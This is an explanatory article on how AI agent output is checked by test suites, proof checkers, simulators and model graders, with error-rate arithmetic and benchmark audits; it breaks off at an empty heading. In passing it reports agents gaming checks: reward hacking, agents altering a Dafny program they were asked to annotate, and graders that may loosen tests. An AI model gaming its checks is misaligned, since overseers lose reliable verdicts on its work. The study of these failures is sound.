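# External verification of AI agent output and selective human review

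## What an external check is and where it enters an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reading what they return. Agents write software, answer research questions and change records in business databases, and a good share of the work they hand over as finished is wrong. So the people who run them check the output before accepting it, using a test suite, a proof checker, a second model with a grading rubric, or a person who reads the doubtful cases. Programmers have long done the same with each other's code. But an agent can often write the test too, and then it matters a great deal which parts of the check are outside its control.

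### A coding agent and its parts

A printing routine in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, left out the brackets around denominators of the form 1/X, so the printed formula meant something different from the stored one. The bug is easy to see but easy to fix incorrectly. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), a study of agents that write bug fixes and tests, works through it in detail.

Suppose an agent gets the bug report and a copy of the code. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a foundation model and a harness, which together act in an environment. The model reads the report and proposes a command. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies the tools, memory and instructions, runs the command and returns the output. The environment here is the SymPy repository. Some harnesses do very little. *Rethinking the Value of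 Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies one, which it calls a scaffold, that gives the model a command line and one sentence of advice about testing edge cases and leaves the rest to the model.

A verifier is any procedure that takes an output and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Chen and colleagues ran their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues in open-source Python projects. Its verifier runs tests for the reported issue on the finished patch, along with regression tests for behaviour that the patch should not have changed.

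### Three meanings of "external"

Say the agent edits the SymPy printer, writes a short test script, runs it, sees it pass and stops. Whether anything external checked the patch depends on which part of the check one means: the evidence, the criterion or the verdict. The evidence may come from running the code or only from a model's opinion of it. The criterion is a statement of what counts as right, and somebody wrote it. Somebody or something also gives the verdict.

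| Check on the SymPy patch | Evidence | Author of the criterion | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rereads its patch | A model's opinion | The agent | The agent |
| The agent runs tests it wrote | Running the code | The agent | The agent |
| The agent runs the project's existing tests and decides whether to stop | Running the code | SymPy's developers | The agent |
| A second model grades the patch against a rubric | A model's opinion | Whoever wrote the rubric | The second model |
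| A benchmark runs its own tests on the finished patch | Running the code | The benchmark's builders and the project's developers | The benchmark's software |

A check is external if the agent cannot write or alter either its criterion or its verdict. Only the checks in the bottom two rows are external. The others are self-checks, even the one that uses the developers' tests, because the agent reads the output and decides what it means (and may have permission to edit the test files).

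Researchers classify these checks differently. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes a software test's pass condition or judges the output directly. For each study, it examines what someone could cite to defend the verdict. In just over half of the studies, there was no specification to cite. The common label "LLM as a judge" describes only how the verdict is produced, and the judge may be relying on a written requirement or on what it learned in training.

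Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, also requires an external check to be independent. A second model is external to the agent but prone to the same kinds of error, so Yin ranks its answer no higher than the agent's own account. That ranking is harsher than the measurements warrant. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, scored 80 recorded runs of an airline-booking agent twice, once with a model grader and once with a program that mostly compared the final database with the correct one. The grader passed 10% of the runs that had failed and failed 21% of those that had succeeded, so its verdicts were informative. However, it used written assertions supplied for each task, so its criterion came from the benchmark and not from a model.

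Yin's point about criteria holds even for formal proof. In one scheme Yin surveys, the proof checker Lean confirms each step of a model's reasoning, but a model also writes the statements that Lean checks, so Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

An external check must also give a verdict that the agent cannot ignore. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) counts a check as verification only if a component separate from the one that produced the work gives the verdict and a controller enforces it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a stricter design in which six model roles may propose what to check and audit the evidence, but an ordinary program computes every verdict, so no model can award a pass.

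The agent with the test script has external evidence but judges it by a criterion it made itself. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliable such checks are. It followed ten agents through command-line tasks and ran the official evaluator on the first complete solution in each run. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They caught 61% of the wrong solutions, and only about half of the solutions that passed their own check were correct. Self-checking was still useful, as accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on average between the first complete solution and the final one.

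One problem with an agent's own tests is that an agent that has misread the bug report will put the same misreading into both the fix and the test. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. Chen and colleagues asked agents to write more tests, or none. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the issues without instructions about tests and on nearly all of them when told to, and it solved 359 of the 500 issues both times. Two models told not to write tests solved 13 and 9 fewer issues. Those differences are within what chance could produce, but with one run per condition, a real loss of that size is also possible. The test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one, so the agents seem to use them largely to see what the code does.

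### Wrong verdicts and the oracle problem

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* applies three tests for the SymPy bug to two patches. The correct patch widens the type check that causes the fault. The wrong patch leaves the type check unchanged and simplifies the input expression, which hides the fault. All three tests fail on the original code, as they should.

A strict test compares the printer's exact output on two expressions with the right answer, and it accepts the correct patch and rejects the wrong one. A loose test requires only that the output differ from the known bad string, so it accepts both patches. When a verifier accepts a wrong output, as the loose test does here, the result is called a false pass. A misaligned test hard-codes the simplified formula that the wrong patch happens to print. It therefore gives the wrong patch a false pass and rejects the correct patch. Rejecting a correct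 output is called a false rejection.

Software testing has older names for freedom from these errors. They apply to a test oracle, the procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect, a term that goes back to William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Both definitions refer to a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, and Barr and colleagues remark that nobody has one outside trivial cases.

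This is the oracle problem: for many tasks, there is no easy way to determine the right output. Mughal and Bilal explain it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". To judge that answer, the tester has to know that 1900 was not a leap year. The calendar supplies the rule here, but most programs compute answers that nobody has worked out beforehand. Testers use partial substitutes. They check a property that any right answer must have (a leap year is divisible by 4), or they run two programs that should agree and investigate the differences. Where these methods fall short, a person has to check the output.

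A test that treats the program's current behavior as correct catches later changes but misses bugs already present. Language models tend to write such tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which tests that models generated from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, down from 25%. The problem is acute for new bug reports because the project often has no test for the bug yet.

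Output is harder to check in fields without formal rules than in software. Yin argues that in medical diagnosis or fact-checking, one can compare a claim with a measurement or a known answer but cannot establish that nothing has been missed.

### Five uses of a verdict

A pass or a fail changes nothing until somebody connects it to a decision. There are five common ways to do so.

1. The verdict can select among attempts. The agent writes, say, eight patches for SymPy, and the harness submits the one that scores best. Model graders can struggle with this because their scores bunch together; *Agent-as-a-Verifier* found many sets of candidates with hardly any margin between the top two.
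2. It can prompt a repair. The failure goes back to the agent, which tries again. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired 49% of the errors that their own checks had caught, and the figure for single models ran from 24% to 76%.
3. It can reward training. Attempts that pass become the examples or the rewards that change the model's weights. If the check has a gap, the model may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.
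4. It can admit a lasting change to the agent. Wang and Qi give the case of an airline agent that cancels bookings without asking the customer. An automated process reads the records, adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's instructions, and a model grader approves the edit, which then goes live. A rule that decides whether a change replaces the current version is an acceptance gate.
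5. It can send a case to a person, a step known as escalation. Wang and Qi's platform holds a change for human sign-off if it has no measurement of the verifier's reliability or no copy of the old version to go back to. Afoud and Wu's agent gives up after a fixed number of rejections and reports which stage failed.

The harm an error does depends on where the check is used. An error in selection or repair affects one answer, but training and acceptance gates change the agent, so a single false pass can keep causing mistakes in later tasks. When people review by exception, they read only the cases that a rule, a score or a colleague has flagged, so nobody reads a case that falsely passes.

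### What would show that the check made the difference

If a coding agent fixes more bugs with a check than it used to without one, a comparison has to rule out other explanations to show that the check caused the gain. The usual ones are more attempts, a better model, keeping old versions, human engineering and easier tasks, and each has appeared in an experiment on agents.

Checks tend to come with retries, which help by themselves. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents six trials at each browser or shopping task and compared three methods of learning from failure with plain retrying. No method beat plain retrying in every setting. Some beat it in some settings (one gained 16 points with a small model on the shopping tasks), so the feedback had some value, but a comparison with a single unaided attempt would have greatly overstated that value.

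When a stronger model writes training data and an external check filters it, some of the gains may come from the stronger model rather than the check. Luo and colleagues had a strong model take over from a weaker one, check its solution and repair it, and kept only the runs that passed the official evaluator. Training on those runs raised the scores of three weaker models by 10 to 17 points. A second training set, in which the strong model did the whole task and the same evaluator filtered the results, gave gains of 1 to 9 points. Both sets used the same filter, so it can't explain the difference in gains. We also can't tell how much the filter contributed, because the experiment had no unfiltered set.

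*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest numbers on keeping old versions. Agents repeatedly rewrote a program that plays the Atari game Breakout, with the same number of proposed rewrites in every condition. With no gate, the final programs averaged 7.7 points. A gate that kept the previous version whenever a rewrite failed the agent's own tests raised the average to 13.9, and replacing those tests with a hidden external audit raised it to 15.4. About four-fifths of the total gain therefore came with the gate and saved copy, and the rest came with the switch to an external audit. This was a pilot with four models, one of which did slightly better under its own tests than under the audit.

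The effect of human engineering is harder to separate from that of the check, because whoever adds a check usually rewrites the harness around it. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, agents without verification answered none of ten questions and a verified version answered eight. They acknowledge that the pilot confounds the checks with what they call guards, code that decides, for example, whether to rerun an action and how much tool output the model receives. Permissions can matter just as much. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, ran a toy program-repair agent 36,864 times with and without counterexamples from the verifier. The counterexamples let the agent reach accepted solutions with fewer verifier calls but did not widen the range of tasks it could solve, whereas changing its permissions added a new task to that range.

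Differences in task difficulty can also distort comparisons between tests. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent fixed 75.8% of bugs when it received a strict test and 40.9% when it received a misaligned one. Without any test, the same agent fixed 67.3% of the first group of bugs and 44.5% of the second. About two thirds of the 35-point gap was therefore present without the tests, because misaligned tests tend to appear on hard bugs. Compared with no test on the same bugs, a strict test raised the fix rate by 8.5 points, a loose one did not change it, and a misaligned one lowered it by 3.6 points.

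A convincing comparison therefore keeps the model, harness, tasks, number of attempts and rule for saving old versions the same, and varies only the verdict. For agents that improve themselves, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that both procedures must start from the same learner, with either the same data or the same budget. Sham treatments also help. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) gave Minecraft agents related, unrelated or shuffled experience, or none. Related experience raised one score by 0.04 and lowered several others, but with five runs per condition, every interval included zero.

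The outcome also needs a measure separate from the check, because picking the candidate with the best score favours candidates that scored well by luck. In one of Wang and Qi's experiments, the reported success rate was 20 points higher than the chosen change achieved on fresh tasks, even with a perfect verifier. The effect did not appear on a second set of tasks.

The same experiment comes close to the ideal design. Wang and Qi took a trusted verifier and flipped its verdicts at random with a set probability, changing nothing else. When the verdicts were no better than coin flips, the change the process picked did 6.7 points worse on fresh tasks than a perfect verifier's pick. Even this difference could be due to chance. The eight candidate changes were so alike that a random choice lost little, and there were only 20 fresh tasks. Wang and Qi estimated that it would take about 220 to tell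 whether the difference is real.

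## How tests, proof checkers and model graders decide, and how they err

How much to trust a pass depends on both the verifier's error rates and how often the agent is right before anyone checks.

### Pass reliability

Let p be the share of an agent's outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that the verifier passes, and f the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, 300 of them correct (p = 0.3), and a test suite has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The suite passes 270 of the 300 correct patches and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. So it accepts 340 patches, of which 79% are correct. That share is the pass reliability:

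pass reliability = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With a better agent, at p = 0.6, the same test suite accepts 540 correct patches and 40 wrong ones, so pass reliability rises to 93% even though the tests haven't changed. If a team upgrades its model and its checks in the same month and then finds fewer bugs in accepted work, the improvement may come entirely from the model.

| Share of outputs correct (p) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.4 |
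|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 79% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 93% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

*Pass reliability when t = 0.9.*

Luo and colleagues' results for agents that check their own work fall roughly in the right-hand column. Reducing false passes improves pass reliability much more than reducing false rejections. At p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, eliminating false rejections would raise pass reliability only from 79% to 81%, while lowering f to 0.01 would raise it to 97%.

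False rejections matter more as agents improve. In the example, 5% of the rejected patches are correct when p = 0.3, and 14% when p = 0.6.

Both t and f depend on which agent's output the verifier checks. Wang and Qi's model grader had t = 0.79 and f = 0.10 on one set of airline runs, but an agent that fails in subtler ways, or one that retries until something passes, could raise f without any change to the grader.

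### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tests' author expected. A pass shows that the program met those expectations on those inputs. Its value depends on where the expectations came from, which has been examined most thoroughly for SWE-bench Verified.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the pull requests (proposed code changes) that originally fixed each issue, so developers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI knew this could cause trouble, so in 2024 it had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500. It stopped reporting scores on those 500 in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. OpenAI's auditors had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its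 o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that passed only if the patch matched some detail of the original fix. One issue was a request for a diagram tool in the Pylint project to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so if a working patch gives the function another name, the import fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue had not described. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three bugs in one function, and the benchmark's tests cover all three, but its description covers only one.

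These flaws produce false rejections, so they lower t and make models look worse than they are. The 59.4% may not hold for the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a model kept failing, and those are more likely to have bad tests. They found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed".

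Bad tests also penalise some models more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django web framework, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from Django's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. A pass on a task like the Django one therefore partly reflects memorisation.

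OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with investigator agents found 200 broken tasks, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. They disagreed most about tests that cover too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%, so the agents were worse at noticing it.

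The best models were meanwhile passing 80.3% of those tasks. If 30% are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark is broken tasks that models still pass, either because the tests are loose or because the models guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

### Patches that a maintainer would merge

Project maintainers also refuse some code that passes its tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers would not accept. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 agent-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have refused about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. Some refusals were about style, but others were about bugs that the tests had missed.

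That estimate already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of the human patches they were shown, all of which the projects had previously merged. The agents also couldn't revise their patches in response to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result applies to first drafts.

FrontierCode is an attempt to build maintainers' judgement into the verifier. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers write tasks for projects they maintain, at over 40 hours per task. For each task, the maintainers listed the criteria a patch has to meet and marked some as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

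Ordinary tests check behaviour, and shell commands check that the project still builds. A program checks that the patch stays within permitted files and size limits, and a model grades readability and design against a written prompt. Two further methods deal with problems already met here:

- To avoid false rejections like the Pylint one, a model edits the tests to fit the names in the agent's patch before the tests run. This should raise t, but a model that may edit a test can also loosen it, so f could rise too.
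- To check the tests that the agent wrote, the harness runs them on the unrepaired code, where they must fail. This catches empty tests. However, all three SymPy tests in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* failed on the unrepaired code, including the loose one and the misaligned one, so it can't catch those.

One of the tasks shows that a patch can produce correct output and still not be mergeable. It asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that a C++ program should use for all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of behaviour could tell the two versions apart. The patch still fails a blocker, because it would break if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text. Whether that should count as a failure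 is a matter of opinion, and here the maintainer's opinion decides.

The quality control looks for both kinds of error. Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference one and sees whether it fails. The results are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues report in one place a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, and in another 81% fewer misclassifications of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. The tasks are private, which protects them from entering training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info".

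The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in a sibling code path that the prompt did not mention. At its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Gemini 4 Argon fell further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. Stricter grading explains only part of these drops, because the tasks also grew, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines.

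A maintainer's decision to merge code doesn't guarantee that the code is correct either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code didn't handle.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, and it also checks the proofs. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step in the proof of a formal statement follows from the rules. A proof that passes establishes that the statement holds in every case it covers, which no finite set of tests can do. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the library's test suite and then proved the code correct for all possible inputs.

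Even a correct proof covers only the property stated in the theorem. For example, the theorem for a compression program might be that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy this theorem, even though it compresses nothing.

Mathematicians now use Lean to check their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for formally verifying a paper that anyone who subscribes to a frontier model can follow. The risk is that the formal statement differs from the paper's. A blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

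Lean accepts that statement as well formed but would reject any proof of it. Mistakes that make a theorem false therefore tend to surface when the proof fails. The dangerous mistakes leave the theorem true but easier to prove, and to find those somebody has to read the statement, which can be long. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The author considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That reasoning holds for mistakes that make the theorem false, as a mistake in one of those definitions probably would.

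In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. Lean would probably have caught the mistake if someone had formalised the faulty argument. But the episode is weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. There was only one underlying error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so a random error would more likely than not have occurred in one of those.

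By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the file covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

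Low false pass rates matter most on problems like these, where few attempts succeed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, about 9% of the number of problems. Suppose, for illustration, that 9% of a model's purported proofs are right. A referee with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would then accept a pile of proofs of which fewer than half were correct. With f = 0.001, the figure would be 99%. (The real p could be quite different, since many attempts may have ended without a purported proof.)

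Lean's own f is tiny but not zero. In July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that let the kernel accept false theorems. The bug had come to light after somebody used AI to help produce an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Lean can export proofs to independently written checkers, and a bogus proof then has to get past each of them. Somebody also has to run the check. Xena's author could not vouch for Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

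Formal checks also work on the behaviour of agents. *VeriSEA* (2026) builds agents as programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proves that they obey given rules whatever the input and however later training changes the models inside them. The agent must not be able to change the rules, since agents asked to annotate a Dafny program have sometimes altered the program instead. On a simulated airline desk, with rules on matters such as refunds and booking changes, the agent broke no rules and completed 52.6% of the tasks. The proof is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what a customer needs.

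### Simulators and measured scores

A simulator computes the effects of an agent's actions in an artificial environment and returns the resulting state. In Wang and Qi's airline runs, a pass means the final simulated bookings were correct. If the agent gave the customer wrong information along the way, the final database does not record it.

Other verifiers measure a quantity and compare it with a threshold. Cognition quotes a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. One test checks that the new code gives the same answers as the old on many kinds of graph. The other measures its speed on random graphs of 300 nodes, each with five neighbours, and requires a geometric mean speed-up of at least 5,000 times. Code that ran 50,000 times faster on one pair of graphs and 500 times faster on another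 would just pass. The measurement is exact, but it shows speed only on that family of graphs and only on average.

A threshold can also come from earlier human work. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, deletes the central contribution from the code of 48 published papers and asks agents to write a better replacement. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. This avoids the Pylint problem because the agent doesn't have to guess the original function names, as long as the surrounding code still works.

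The hard part is choosing what to measure, because the same models on the same tasks can seem to improve at very different rates. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments, and a fixed second agent wrote the code, so that coding skill would not affect the result. Frontier models have doubled their performance about every 3 months since December 2025 when scored by how much computing they need to match an expert's result. When they are scored by the final result, their performance doubles every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

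### Model graders

A model grader receives the output and some instructions, often a rubric with several criteria, and returns a score or a preference. A pass means that this model, with this prompt, judged the output good enough. Whether that judgement is reliable has to be tested for each use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, using a modest sample labelled by people. In trials with six models and ten datasets, models could sometimes replace people, and changing the prompt changed how well they graded. An organisation that rewords its rubric should therefore measure t and f again.

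For many tasks, the only available labels are opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

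With 92 pairs, that 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The human figure comes from pairs chosen because people were sure about them, so agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower.

A low score on TASTE could mean that the models judge research badly or that they judge it differently from this group of researchers, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. Either would be a problem for someone who wants a grader to stand in for those researchers. Sherburn's tests, which were scored on results rather than opinions, provide some evidence that models can have good research judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing that the best human expert used to reach the same result (the 95% interval for the human-to-model ratio is 1.15 to 4.37). However, those tests involved designing the next experiment on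 a fixed problem, which is a different task from picking a promising proposal.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes several systematic errors in model graders. A model that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, or the longer one even if the extra text adds nothing. Showing the model each pair in both orders exposes the preference for the first answer. The preference for length is harder to remove because longer answers are often better. The paper also reports signs that models favour their own answers, but its data were too limited to confirm this.

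Mathematics problems with known answers make it easier to measure how well models grade their own work. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models answer 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination eight times each and then choose among their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%, which means it chose a wrong answer on 11 problems it had solved at least once.

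Jain then let other models choose. A stronger model from a different family raised the share of correct picks by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. Jain concludes that an outside grader helps only if it is at least as capable as the model it grades. But on 86 problems, those differences amount to three and two problems, too few to support a rule. The 11 lost problems are firmer evidence that a model may fail to recognise a right answer even when it can produce one.

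Several weak graders can be more accurate together than any one alone, provided they make different mistakes. If 30% of an agent's outputs are correct (p = 0.3), and a grader passes 70% of correct outputs (t = 0.7) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3), then half of the outputs it passes are correct. If five such graders vote and err independently, the majority passes 84% of correct outputs and 16% of wrong ones, and 69% of the outputs it passes are correct.

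With better graders, it can make sense to require that all of them agree. Two independent graders with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would both pass only 1% of the wrong outputs, which raises pass reliability at p = 0.3 from 79% to 97%. Together they would also reject 19% of the correct outputs, instead of 10% with one grader. But language models are trained on much the same text and tend to accept the same wrong answers. If half of the wrong outputs that one grader passes also pass the other, pass reliability is 87%, and if the two always err together, the second adds nothing. This overlap can't be calculated from their separate error rates, so someone has to run both graders on the same labelled examples and count the wrong outputs that both pass.

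## Using checks to select and repair answers within one task

A harness can act on a verifier's verdict before the task ends. It can ask the agent for several attempts and submit one that passed, or send a failed attempt back for repair. Both methods usually raise accuracy, but they also give the agent extra attempts, and neither removes wrong answers that pass the verifier.

### Selecting among attempts

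Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug correctly (p = 0.3) and makes k independent attempts. The chance that at least one of them is correct is known as coverage:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With eight attempts, coverage is 94%, but the harness still has to pick a correct patch from the eight, so accuracy reaches 94% only if the verifier is perfect.

A verifier that passes 90% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.4) passes 55% of all the patches here, and its pass reliability is 49%, as in the earlier table. If the harness keeps requesting patches until one passes, the patch it submits has a 49% chance of being correct, however many attempts it took. Allowing more attempts only makes it more likely that some patch passes.

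Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for this. If s is the share of all attempts that pass (here 55%) and the harness submits a random one of those that passed, then

accuracy = pass reliability × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Verifier with t = 0.9, f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 39% |
| 4 | 76% | 47% |
| 8 | 94% | 49% |
| 100 | 100% | 49% |

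*Share of tasks solved when p = 0.3.*

When the agent makes only one attempt, the faulty verifier gives worse results than no verifier, because it rejects some correct patches and the harness has no other patch to submit. Iyengar found this in recorded runs of a coding agent on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues when the harness submitted every patch, and 25.1% when it submitted only those that a model grader rated at least 50% likely to be correct. This scoring treats a missing patch as no better than a wrong one, so a team that would much rather have no patch than a wrong one might still want the grader.

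### Hard tasks get the most attempts

The formula for coverage assumes that every task is equally hard, so it greatly overestimates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. At that rate, the formula gives 96% coverage after ten attempts. Iyengar's estimate, based on the success rate for each problem, is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

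*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first showed how false passes limit retrying, and how uneven task difficulty makes this limit worse. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the tasks that the harness keeps retrying are mostly hard ones. Nearly every attempt at these is wrong, so a pass is likely to be false.

The effect can be large. Suppose that half the tasks are easy (p = 0.55) and half are hard (p = 0.05), so the average is still 0.3, and the verifier is the same as before. Then 49% of the patches that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with only 19% of those that pass on the fifth attempt after four failed the check. If the harness retries every task until a patch passes, it gets 42% of the tasks right, less than the 49% it would get if all the tasks were equally hard.

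Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem with each model and used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which passing solutions were correct. One problem is to find the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

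Solutions that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, passing solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could raise their accuracy to that level.

The study also examined how many attempts are worth making when wrong answers do harm. When a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing is free. If the harm is great enough, it is best to make no attempts. The limit depends heavily on the model. For some models, the share of false passes rose only slowly with more attempts, and it was worth continuing for much longer when errors did little harm.

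Iyengar found that, on the same kind of problem, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong solutions passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing solutions that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that passed. Both results can hold. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every correct solution passes, then at these pass rates 88% of the weak model's passing solutions are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they tend to be harder to catch, which raises f.

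A verifier that gives scores is easier to adjust. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models (models trained to score answers), with a fixed passing score for each. Under 16 of them, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. That number fell to 9 after Iyengar reset the passing scores so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed.

### Votes, panels and mixed teams

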